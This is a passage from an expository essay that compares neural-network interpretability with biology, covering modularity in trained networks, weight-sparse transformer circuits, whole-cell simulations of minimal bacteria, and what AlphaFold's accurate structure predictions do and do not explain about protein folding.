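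Evidence for connection costs is strongest where connections are physical. Several studies suggest that nervous systems keep their total wiring short, which would make sense if long nerve fibres take a lot of resources to build and run. For gene networks, Clune and colleagues could only suggest possible costs, such as limited space for transcription factors to bind near a gene. Gene duplication may also cause modularity, since it can copy a whole group of interacting parts. Biologists have not settled how much each cause contributes, and the answer may differ between brains and gene networks.

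### Modules in trained networks

Daniel Filan and others looked for modules in small image classifiers. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), they treated neurons as nodes and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of their connections. An algorithm then divided the neurons into twelve groups while trying to keep a quantity called the n-cut low:

n-cut = ½ × the sum over groups of (strength of links leaving the group / total strength of links at its nodes)

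For the two triangles, one link leaves each group and each group contains seven link ends, so the n-cut is ½ × (1/7 + 1/7), or 0.14. A lower value means more clearly separated groups. To see whether training had arranged the weights in groups, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and measured the n-cut again.

Trained networks were usually more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than their shuffled versions. An earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found a much stronger effect in networks trained with dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training. In Espinosa-Soto's simulations, randomly perturbing the genes' starting states also increased modularity.

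These clusters are found from the weights alone, so they don't show what each cluster does. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested function by measuring how much worse the network performs without a cluster, and how consistently the cluster's neurons respond to the same input features. Some clusters passed these tests, so the weights can indicate where to look for specialised parts. This is much weaker than the separation between Simon's rooms, where one number describes everything a room does to its neighbours.

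Róbert Csordás and others started from functions instead. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), they froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask that kept or removed each weight, so that the remaining weights could still perform one subtask. They also reversed the mask, removing the weights it had kept. If the network then failed at that subtask but not at another, the removed weights were needed only for the first.

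The networks often had specialised weights for different operations, but when they had to perform the same operation on two different pairs of numbers, they generally learned it separately for each pair instead of reusing the same weights. An engineer would probably have built one adder and used it twice. Interpretability researchers who understand one copy may therefore still have to find and check the other.

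### Gradient descent and tinkering

Gradient descent, the standard training rule, resembles tinkering in some ways. It has no plan, starts from its current weights, and keeps changes that help immediately. Jacob noted that tinkerers who tackle the same problem tend to end up with different solutions, as octopuses and vertebrates did with their eyes. Similarly, the Clock and Pizza networks use different methods for the same additions.

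Ordinary training has no counterpart to gene duplication, which copies a working part and leaves the copy free to change. This may help explain why Csordás and others found so little reuse. Where language models do reuse an operation, engineers have often built the reuse into the architecture, for instance by applying the same weights at every position in a text.

The watchmaker argument is also weaker for training. Simon described a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. Training gets something like a click for every weight, so it can find a complicated solution without first assembling stable subunits. There is therefore less reason to expect it to produce modules.

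Engineers often add the sum of the squared weights to the loss, but this penalty doesn't work like a connection cost either. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal, and a third must receive that signal at strength 1. One connection of weight 1 adds 1² = 1 to the penalty, while two connections of weight ½ add only ½² + ½² = ½. The penalty is therefore smaller with two connections, even though a cost per connection would be larger. Penalising squared weights can still remove useless computation, as it removed the memorised answers from the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

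Whether a network becomes modular also depends on how mutations change its weights. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that mutations which add a random number to a weight rarely produce modules. When the goal itself is modular, mutations that multiply a weight by a random number produce modules more readily, because a weight near zero tends to stay there.

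Gradient descent combines features of additive and multiplicative change. It adds an amount to each weight, but the amount depends on other weights. If a signal x passes through two weights in a row, the output is w₂w₁x, and the adjustment to w₁ is proportional to w₂. When both weights are near zero, neither changes much. Unused paths that are weak therefore tend to stay weak, but networks usually start with many paths that are already strong enough to change quickly.

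A language model has to combine grammar, facts and reasoning in many ways, but engineers mix the training data so that each step averages over many kinds of text. This is closer to one large fixed goal than to Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. Espinosa-Soto's simulations may be a better comparison, because they required one network to produce several different results. If tasks interfere with each other in a language model, training may similarly favor keeping them apart. Under the superposition hypothesis, though, the model can still work when features that rarely occur together overlap.

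### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers who want modular networks can change the training. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark gave every neuron a position in space and added a cost for long, strong connections to the loss:

cost = λ × the sum of (length of connection × size of weight)

Here λ sets how much the cost matters. Neurons could also swap places when this shortened the wiring. Small networks trained this way on formulas and simple classification tasks often separated into visible modules. Such results can depend on the training method. Clune and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a cost on length produced modules, but other researchers could not replicate the result with different learning algorithms.

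In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter rule to language models trained on computer code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity.

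These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One early neuron detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. Removing these parts from the full model badly damaged its performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

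Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did make mistakes on longer lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The explanation therefore predicted a failure on inputs outside the original task, which is stronger evidence than a good match on the examples used to find the circuit.

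Such a circuit can be sparsely wired without being an isolated module. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may be inactive on this task but important on another, so researchers would have to examine them to describe everything these components do.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses this problem by trying to explain single weights across the text a model reads, instead of one task at a time. It tested one of Gao's models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense language model Pythia-70m. It found explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. This is evidence that sparse training makes parts easier to explain in general,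 not only in circuits that researchers selected for simplicity.

Among models of the same total size, those with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits but were less capable, as measured by a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both circuit size and loss, so it can offset some of the lost capability. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and even GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most advanced models.

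Training for sparseness shows that a network can do some language tasks with parts that people can understand, much as the toggle switch showed that two genes are enough for a stable memory. It does not show whether the dense models people actually use have such parts. Someone who can accept a weaker model may not need to know, because they can use the sparse one, but anyone who has to judge the safety of an existing dense model still needs to find out.

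Gao and colleagues have begun to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. Training encourages computations that start in one model and finish in the other to give the dense model's predictions. The results are preliminary, and a sparse model could match these predictions while computing them differently between the bridges. Researchers can test for this by changing one feature in the sparse model, translating the change, and checking whether the dense model's later activations and output change as the sparse circuit predicts.

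## Whole-system simulation: what complete models of a cell explain

Biologists have also simulated whole cells on a computer. They want a program that represents every gene and every kind of molecule, calculates what each one does from moment to moment, and grows and divides like the living cell. Neural networks give a reason to doubt that such a program would explain the cell, even though it would account for all the cell's parts and their interactions. A neural network is already a program that researchers can run in full, and they still do not understand it.

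### A bacterium in 28 parts

Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012), in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, described the first model that could reasonably be said to cover a whole organism. It simulates *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite with only 525 genes that infects the human urinary and genital tracts. The researchers took more than 1,900 parameters from over 900 publications, and according to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, the code is nearly 3,000 pages long. According to the Center for Reproducible Biomedical Modeling, the model represents the functions of 401 genes. It omits the functions of the other 124 because too little was known about them.

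Different processes in a cell need different kinds of mathematics, so Karr and colleagues sorted the genes into 28 processes and modelled each one separately. For the breakdown of RNA and proteins, they gave each molecule a fixed chance of being destroyed each second. For metabolism they used flux balance analysis, which needs few measured reaction speeds. This method searches for the combination of reaction rates that lets the cell grow fastest without any substance running out or piling up.

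The processes meet in a shared list of quantities, x, which includes the number of copies of each molecule and the size and shape of the cell. In every simulated second, the program divides the available supplies among the processes, runs each process on its own, and adds up the changes:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₈

Suppose the cell has 1,000 fuel molecules, and making proteins would use 900 and making RNA 300. The program might allocate 750 to proteins and 250 to RNA, then recalculate everything for the next second. Within that second, no process responds to any other. Karr and colleagues assumed that this makes little difference over so short a time, much as one can treat the rooms in Herbert Simon's building separately for the first few hours.

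### Predictions and mismatches

The model reproduced the bacterium's doubling time and chemical composition, but the researchers had used those figures to build it. It also did fairly well on data they had held back. For instance, its predicted concentrations of small molecules were within a factor of ten of those in *E. coli* for every molecule in one data set and for 70 per cent in another.

A harder test was to delete each gene in turn and see whether the simulated cell survived. The model agreed with experiments for 79 per cent of genes. But *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that 382 of 525 genes are essential, so calling every gene essential would have been right 73 per cent of the time. The model's advantage over that baseline is statistically significant but small.

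In *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model* (2013), Sanghvi, Regot and colleagues compared simulated and measured growth rates for 86 strains that survive the loss of one gene. For 84 per cent of the strains, they found no statistically significant difference between the two rates. They pointed out that guessing the normal growth rate for every strain would have succeeded for 94 per cent.

The model's failures were more useful than its successes. In one case, it predicted that bacteria without the gene *lpdA* would die, though an earlier experiment had classed the gene as non-essential. New measurements showed that these bacteria survive but grow much more slowly than normal. Karr and colleagues searched the genome for another enzyme that could be doing part of the missing enzyme's job, and found one with a similar sequence, Nox. According to the model, Nox would need only about 5 per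 cent of its capacity to do this. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test directly whether Nox catalyses the reaction.

Sanghvi and colleagues did test three similar cases. Each time, the model contained an enzyme that could partly replace the lost one, but its speed came from a different organism. They calculated the speed that would make the simulated growth match the real growth, then produced the three enzymes and measured their speeds. The measurements agreed with the predictions, and the model's original speeds were wrong by factors of ten to ten thousand. For one enzyme, the predicted range had no upper limit, which made agreement easier.

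Biologists had measured most of the whole-cell model's parameters one at a time, which is a risky basis for prediction if the model is sloppy. Combining them in one simulation of a working cell revealed which values could not be right. Modeling each process separately would have hidden these errors.

### The smallest genome

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute instead wanted a cell simple enough that they could work out what every one of its genes does. In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues started with a synthetic version of another mycoplasma that had 901 genes, and tried to remove everything it could live without.

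The designers based their first design on the published literature and limited gene-disruption experiments. They divided the genome into eight segments and tested each one in a cell whose other seven segments were unchanged. Only one of the eight produced living cells, and those grew poorly. The designers had removed many genes that a cell can survive without but needs for healthy growth.

With better data, Hutchison and colleagues produced eight reduced genome segments that each worked in an otherwise normal cell, but a cell with all eight was dead. This was mainly because some genes could stand in for one another, like the backup heads in GPT-2, so tests that removed one gene at a time had made them look dispensable. When one segment lacked a gene and another lacked its substitute, the cell lost an essential function. The team identified 26 genes as candidates to put back, and after further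 rounds they had a living cell, JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes. It doubles about every three hours, compared with one hour for the original cell.

The builders could not say what 149 of those genes do. For 84 they knew only the general type of activity, such as moving some substance across the membrane, and for 65 they knew nothing. They had chosen almost every gene because the cell needed it, yet they did not understand what nearly a third of the genes did. Their success shows how far one can get by trial and error, and that being able to build a system does not guarantee understanding it. Engineers who train neural networks are in the same position.

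The number has fallen since, though the counts use different standards. In 2019, *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* listed 91 genes with unclear functions among the 452 protein-coding genes of JCVI-syn3A, a sturdier descendant with a few genes restored. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* gives a figure of 30, but only for essential genes. For the original minimal cell, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports 56 proteins with no predicted function. That figure leaves out genes whose general type of activity was already known, so it should be compared with a starting number closer to 65 than to 149.

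Mushegian and colleagues proposed molecular functions for about a quarter of the 56 by comparing their sequences, and the shapes that the AI system AlphaFold predicts for them, with those of known proteins. One is probably a transporter for a sugar or for the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Another, which the cell needs for healthy growth, resembles toxins that destroy RNA, and nobody knows why a minimal cell should need it. Several others look like familiar enzymes but lack the amino acids that catalyze the reactions, so the resemblance does not show what they do now. All these proposals still need to be tested by experiment.

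### A life cycle in space and time

JCVI-syn3A has become the favourite subject for whole-cell simulation. In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) simulated its reactions through a cell cycle, with the cell's geometry taken from images of frozen cells. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (March 2026) simulated the complete cycle in three dimensions, from growth and DNA copying to division. In this simulation, the chromosome moves through a crowded interior, and the membrane grows as the cell adds new fats and proteins to it.

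The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that simulating one 105-minute cell cycle takes six days, even with a separate graphics processor for the DNA. The simulation is therefore more than 80 times slower than the cell. Chance events make every simulated cell different, but the average simulated cycle came within two minutes of the real one. The model also matches measured numbers of ribosomes, the machines that make proteins, and the average lifetimes of RNA molecules. Some of this agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers also used experiments to guide the simulation. For example, images of real cells constrained how the simulated cell grows.

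It also does not simulate every atom. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes how one might model the same bacterium in nearly that much detail. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) takes a step towards this with a structure containing 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules. The structure has half the diameter of a real cell, and so about an eighth of the volume. It is a starting arrangement for a simulation and does not yet have a life cycle.

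The genes of unknown function limit all these models, and more computing power cannot fix this. A program can simulate the production of a protein and count the copies, but it cannot calculate the effects of an activity that nobody has identified. If the simulated cell still divides on time, either the protein has little influence on timing or another part of the model compensates for the missing influence.

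### Larger cells and learned models

*E. coli* has more than ten times as many genes as *M. genitalium* and fifty times as many molecules, according to an early project description from the Krell Institute. Derek Macklin and others published a large but partial model of it in 2020. *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* explains that they used the model to cross-check data that many laboratories had collected in different ways, and found that the data were inconsistent. As with *M. genitalium*, the simulation was most informative where it failed. With the measured output of its ribosomes and RNA-making enzymes, for instance, the simulated cell could not grow as fast as real ones do.

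Some researchers have stopped specifying mechanisms at all. They train neural networks on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells, and hope that these "virtual cells" will predict what happens when someone alters a gene or adds a drug. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven such models with very simple rules. One test used leukaemia cells in which other researchers had increased the activity of either one gene or two. The simple rule for a pair of genes was to add their separate effects:

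change(A and B) = change(A) + change(B)

None of the seven models beat this rule. The rule ignores interactions between the genes by design, so whatever the models had learned about interactions did not make them more accurate overall. Newer models trained on more data may do better. Even an accurate virtual cell would give a biologist a second opaque system, though one far easier to experiment on than the real cell.

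### Full access without understanding

A neural network's weights and the rules for combining them are the entire system, and a copy computes exactly what the original does. Researchers therefore don't have to reconstruct the network from 900 publications, as they did for the cell model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the neural network researcher's position to that of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body and the shape of every relevant molecule. Because knowing all this about neural networks has not brought an understanding of them, they call the networks an example of the pitfalls of reductionism.

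They explain the gap with three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any system that processes information: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. Researchers know essentially everything about how a network is implemented, but they want to know the algorithm.

Understanding, on this account, involves compression. Record the position of an ideal pendulum a hundred times a second for an hour, and you have 360,000 numbers. The formula

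x(t) = A cos(ωt + φ)

reproduces all of them from three, the size A, speed ω and starting point φ of the swing. It also gives the position at times nobody recorded. Being short is not enough, though, because a compressed computer file is shorter than the original and usually no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the steps of an explanation should match the steps inside the network, and not only give the same final answer.

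Their argument refutes the idea that complete low-level knowledge is automatically an explanation, but it is much weaker against component-level explanation. They defend mechanistic interpretability, which they define as the search for step-by-step causal accounts in terms of a network's parts, though they argue that single weights are the wrong parts to use.

Their claim that researchers understand each part of a network is also ambiguous. Researchers know the arithmetic a neuron performs, but usually not its role. Cell modellers have the opposite problem. Karr and colleagues knew the role of 401 genes but lacked reliable numbers for many of them. They had to explain the parts before they could write the program, so the simulated cell's growth was evidence for their explanations. Running a neural network provides no such evidence, because it runs whether or not anyone can explain it.

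### From a simulation to an explanation

The *M. genitalium* model produced one result that still had to be explained. Before a cell copies its DNA, proteins have to assemble where the copying will start. The time this took varied by 64 per cent across simulated cells, and the time spent copying varied by 39 per cent, yet the length of the whole cell cycle varied by only 9 per cent.

Karr and colleagues found the reason by comparing simulated cells. A cell that starts copying its DNA late has had more time to stockpile the building blocks, so it copies faster. Suppose a cell makes 5,000 building blocks an hour and needs 30,000, so it cannot finish before hour six. If it starts copying at hour two, it soon uses up its stock and has to wait for more, and copying takes four hours. If it starts at hour four, it has 20,000 in stock and copying takes only two hours, so it also finishes at hour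 six.

This explanation uses one collective quantity, the stock of building blocks, and almost nothing else from 3,000 pages of code. It would apply to any cell in which supplies limit copying, and it leads to new predictions, such as that the cycle should become less regular if the cell has unlimited building blocks. It remains a hypothesis about the living bacterium, but biologists would have struggled to find it without the simulation, which let them follow every molecule in 128 cells. To trust it, they also had to know how the cell makes and uses the building blocks.

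Interpretability researchers can use a network in the same way, and check a proposed explanation against the real thing at almost no cost. What they cannot do is learn how the network behaves on inputs they have not tried. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n random trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in a million inputs, a million trials give a 63 per cent chance of seeing it, and a 95 per cent chance takes about three million. Rarer failures take proportionally more trials, and the inputs people worry about may not resemble random ones. A good explanation can shorten the search by indicating where to look. For example, the account of the bracket-counting circuit led Gao and colleagues to try longer lists.

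The simulation also leaves out everything outside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people mostly deal with systems in which a model uses tools or works with other models. Researchers can replay everything the model computed, but not the responses of a website that has since changed or a person who would now answer differently.

A short explanation may also not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, without arguing for it, that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such networks. If networks rely heavily on concepts that no human can grasp, a complete simulation will still work, but the search for explanations will stall.

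### Was access the obstacle in biology?

Defenders of interpretability can reply that cells were hard to explain mainly because biologists could not measure them. Whole-cell modelling gives this reply some support. *M. genitalium* is so hard to grow and observe that Karr and colleagues took much of their data from other organisms, and the enzyme speeds they borrowed caused several of the model's errors. Hutchison and colleagues had to build and test new genomes to discover pairs of redundant genes, whereas a researcher can remove two parts of a neural network at once in seconds. If biology was slow mainly because of such difficulties, interpretability should go much faster.

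A system can be hard to explain even when every part of it can be measured. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in a simulated chip, but standard methods still failed to reveal how it worked. Méloux and colleagues had every weight of a tiny XOR network and found thousands of explanations that fitted. Such access makes it easy to reject a wrong explanation, if someone has thought of a test that distinguishes it from the right one. Researchers still have to find the right explanation and the variables in which to state it.

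Biologists can also learn what a gene does from experiments already done on genes with similar sequences in other species, which is how Karr and colleagues identified most gene functions in *M. genitalium*. This works because the genes descend from common ancestors. Interpretability researchers largely lack this help, because separately trained networks have no common ancestor and very few of their individual neurons match. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar neuron therefore usually has to work out its role through new experiments on that network, though these experiments are quick and exact.

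## Prediction tests: protein structures without a theory of folding

The builders of whole-cell models had to explain a cell's processes before they could simulate them. DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2, by contrast, predicts the structures of most proteins about as accurately as experiments can measure them, although its designers had no complete theory of how proteins fold. It is therefore a good test of what prediction can achieve without an explanation of the mechanism.

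*Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* divides protein folding into three problems, crediting the division to Ken Dill and others: predicting which structure a chain of amino acids takes, explaining how the chain gets there so quickly, and explaining, from the forces between atoms, why that structure is stable. AlphaFold 2's designers set out to solve only the prediction problem.

### One structure among many

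In the 1950s Christian Anfinsen began to study ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids. Eight of these carry a sulphur group that can bond with another, which gives four bonds across the chain. One sulphur group can pair with any of seven others, the next free one with any of five, and so on, so the number of possible pairings is

7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105

The working enzyme has only one of the possible pairings. *Studies on the Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (Anfinsen, 1972) describes how researchers let the bonds form while a chemical, urea, kept the chain unfolded. This produced a mixture of pairings with about 1 per cent of the normal activity, roughly what chance would give. When they removed the urea and added a little of a substance that lets the bonds break and re-form, the mixture turned into normal ribonuclease.

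Because this happened without a cell's help, the sequence of amino acids must determine the structure, at least in suitable surroundings. Anfinsen proposed that a protein settles into the arrangement with the lowest free energy, the quantity Ackers and colleagues used to calculate the states of the lambda switch. *The Anfinsen Dogma*, which describes a recent repeat of the experiments, reports that ribonuclease recovers fully only in a solution that reshuffles the bonds, and that the correct bonds help create the structure instead of just holding it in place. Both findings correct the textbook account but don't change the conclusion about the sequence.

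Another of Anfinsen's results shows how hard it can be to explain a protein piece by piece. A bacterial enzyme called nuclease has 149 amino acids, and the first 126 include all those that take part in the reaction it catalyzes. On their own, these 126 had about 0.12 per cent of the normal activity, because the chain needs the other 23 to hold its shape.

In *How to Fold Graciously*, Levinthal (1969) asked how a protein chain could reach its folded structure so quickly. A protein of 150 amino acids has about 450 variable angles, which allow about 10³⁰⁰ arrangements even if the angles are measured only coarsely. Proteins fold within seconds, long enough to pass through at most about 10⁸ of them. Levinthal concluded that interactions between nearby amino acids form quickly and guide the rest of the folding, and that the final structure need not be the one with the lowest energy.

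If each of 100 amino acids has three possible arrangements, there are 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, and trying one per picosecond would take about 10²⁸ years. This arithmetic assumes that nothing steers the chain towards the right structure. As Rose notes in *Protein folding*, Robert Zwanzig and others showed that a search with a suitable bias towards the correct arrangement is fast enough. If each amino acid could settle into its correct arrangement independently, a few hundred trials would be enough, as with Herbert Simon's safe, where each dial clicks at the correct setting. Real amino acids affect one another, so folding is harder than that but much easier than a blind search.

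*From Levinthal to pathways to funnels* (Dill and Chan, 1997) describes the theory that grew out of this idea. The theory treats each arrangement of the chain as a point on a landscape, with its energy as the height. Levinthal's search takes place on a flat golf course with a single hole, but the landscape of a real protein is more like a bumpy funnel. As the chain forms favourable contacts, it moves downhill and has fewer arrangements left to try. Molecules that start in different arrangements therefore take different routes to the same structure, and they can reach the lowest energy quickly.

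Theorists developed this picture with highly simplified chains, such as beads on a grid, and some of their models came from the physics of spin glasses. Like the higher-level theories physicists use for magnets, it explains a general behavior, in this case how proteins can fold quickly, but does not specify the structure of any particular protein. Simulating the forces between atoms could in principle predict a structure, but such simulations need enormous amounts of computing even for moderately sized proteins, and their models of the forces have not been accurate enough.

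### The blind contest

Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have recently determined but not yet made public. After lining up each prediction with the real structure, assessors can measure its error as

√((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)/n)

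where each d is the distance between the predicted and real positions of one amino acid.

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). These figures leave out the worst 5 per cent of positions in each protein. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The contest ranks entrants by the sum of their z-scores, which measure how far each prediction is above the average entry. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0, and its closest competitor scored 92.1, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the entries, judged many of the predictions essentially indistinguishable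 from experimental structures.

Much of the information comes from evolution. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolutionary time, even if they are far apart in the chain. Suppose position 20 usually has a positive charge and position 75 a negative one, but in some species both charges are reversed. The two positions probably touch, because a change at one would have harmed the protein unless the other changed too.

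AlphaFold 2 takes as input a protein's sequence and a set of related sequences, mostly from other species. It keeps one table of activations for the positions in these sequences and another for every pair of positions in the target protein. A stack of 48 blocks updates both tables. The pair table has to describe a possible object in space, so the distances between any three positions i, j and k must satisfy

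d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j)

If i is 5 Å from k and k is 4 Å from j, then i and j can be at most 9 Å apart. The designers therefore let the network update each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that includes it, though the result doesn't have to obey this limit. A final module turns the tables into coordinates, and the network feeds its output back in several times to refine it. Training adjusts the weights so that the coordinates match known structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

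The designers built in some geometry but no theory of folding. After the network predicts a structure, a conventional model of atomic forces makes small adjustments to it. Jumper and colleagues found that these adjustments fix details such as unrealistic bonds but do not make the predictions more accurate.

By 2026 the same approach covered much more than single proteins. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). The model Boltz-2 also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. But *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a review from April 2026, reports that AlphaFold still tends to predict one stable structure for proteins that need several. For the enzyme adenylate kinase, it predicts the closed form accurately but misses the open form.

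### What an accurate structure leaves open

*Protein folds vs. protein folding* (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) compares AlphaFold to fast-forwarding to the last scene of a film, which shows the ending but not the reasons for it. Experiments on the models support the comparison.

In 2022, Carlos Outeiral and others tested whether the intermediate structures from eight prediction methods, including AlphaFold 2, resemble the stages of real folding. These structures contained some information about how proteins fold, but a simple rule based on features such as chain length predicted the experimental results better. This is not surprising, because AlphaFold 2's final module moves each amino acid independently and often breaks the chain along the way, so no real protein could follow the same route.

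Some proteins switch between two quite different folds as part of their normal function. In 2022 Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter ran AlphaFold 2 on 98 of them, and 94 per cent of its predictions matched one known fold but not the other. These proteins are consistent with Anfinsen's view that sequence and surroundings together determine structure, since the surroundings can change. But AlphaFold 2's input does not describe the surroundings.

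A mutation can make a protein much less stable without changing its folded shape. If folding lowers the free energy by ΔG, then

folded molecules / unfolded molecules = exp(ΔG/RT)

where RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. With a ΔG of 5, about one molecule in 4,000 is unfolded at any moment. If a mutation lowers ΔG to 2, it is about one in 30, which may be enough to cause disease. In 2023 Marina Pak and others compared measured changes in stability with the changes in AlphaFold 2's confidence after the same mutations, and found very little correlation. The designers did not intend the confidence score to measure stability, so this is a limit on what users can infer from it more than a failed prediction.

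A more direct test is to change the input so that basic chemistry determines the answer. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill did this in 2025 with AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. They took a protein that binds the fuel molecule ATP and replaced the amino acids in its binding pocket with glycine, the smallest one, which removes most of the interactions that hold ATP there. The models still put ATP in the pocket. When the researchers filled the pocket with a bulky amino acid instead, the models still tended to put ATP there, in some cases with atoms overlapping. The models had apparently learned that ATP binds to proteins of this family, but gave too little weight to the physical interactions that make it bind.

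*On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) looked for small changes to a sequence that greatly alter the predicted structure. For an immune receptor with 904 amino acids, the altered prediction differed from the original by 24.9 Å, yet AlphaFold's average confidence stayed at about 90 out of 100. Nobody measured the structure of the altered protein, and a difference this large can arise when two accurately predicted sections shift relative to each other. Still, the result shows that the confidence score can stay almost the same when the prediction changes greatly.

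### Something like an energy function

*Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) reports that James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 had learned some physics, in the form of an accurate energy function. They gave the network a protein's sequence and a candidate structure, but no related sequences, and ranked the candidates by the network's confidence. The ranking closely followed how similar each candidate was to the real structure. On this account, the related sequences solve Levinthal's search problem by leading the network to roughly the right arrangement, and the energy function then guides it to the best arrangement nearby.

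The experiment is good evidence that AlphaFold 2 does more than look up relatives of the target protein. But a score can rank candidate structures of natural proteins correctly without representing the forces that make them stable. The ATP test used later models, but it shows how such a score could fail on proteins with ruined binding pockets, because the archive contains few of them.

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activations of ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2. They concentrated on two simple shapes, the helix, in which the chain coils, and the hairpin, in which it doubles back so that two strands lie side by side. When they copied activations from a protein with one shape into the network while it processed a protein with the other, the network produced the first protein's shape in about 40 per cent of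 attempts. Copying activations for single amino acids worked mainly in the first few blocks, and copying activations for pairs worked mainly in the later ones.

Lu and colleagues then found a direction in the activations that separates positively charged amino acids from negatively charged ones. They shifted the activations for two neighbouring helices opposite ways along it, as if giving the helices opposite charges, and hairpins formed in all three models. In ESMFold, giving both strands of a hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 Å apart. So the networks use charge as physics predicts, at least for these shapes. They could have learned this from the many natural hairpins whose facing strands have opposite charges, without learning a general energy function. Some of the altered structures also had broken chains or overlapping atoms.

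Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, measured how the geometry develops across OpenFold's 48 layers. A simple formula applied to the pair activations predicted the final distances increasingly well, accounting for 50 per cent of the variation at the start and 93 per cent at the end. Violations of the triangle inequality fell during two separate periods. But they followed a similar course when the researchers shuffled the formula's errors among pairs at similar distances, so the decline may partly reflect smaller errors rather than a step that corrects triangles. They leave that question to further experiments.

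The evidence best supports the view that these networks have learned some real physical regularities, but also depend on patterns that hold among natural proteins and can fail when someone alters the chemistry.

### Reading biology out of the models

If a network has learned regularities that biologists don't know, interpretability could turn its predictions into explanations. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, adapted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Boltz-2. A protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 ordered pairs, too many to analyse separately, so they first summarised each position's part in all its pairs. They then compared the latents with labels in a protein database, using a score that combines precision P and recall R:

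F₁ = 2PR/(P + R)

One latent picked out the active sites of protein-cutting enzymes (score 0.93), and another picked out bonds between sulphur atoms (0.79). In the better of two layers, 29 per cent of the labelled concepts had a latent that scored at least 0.5.

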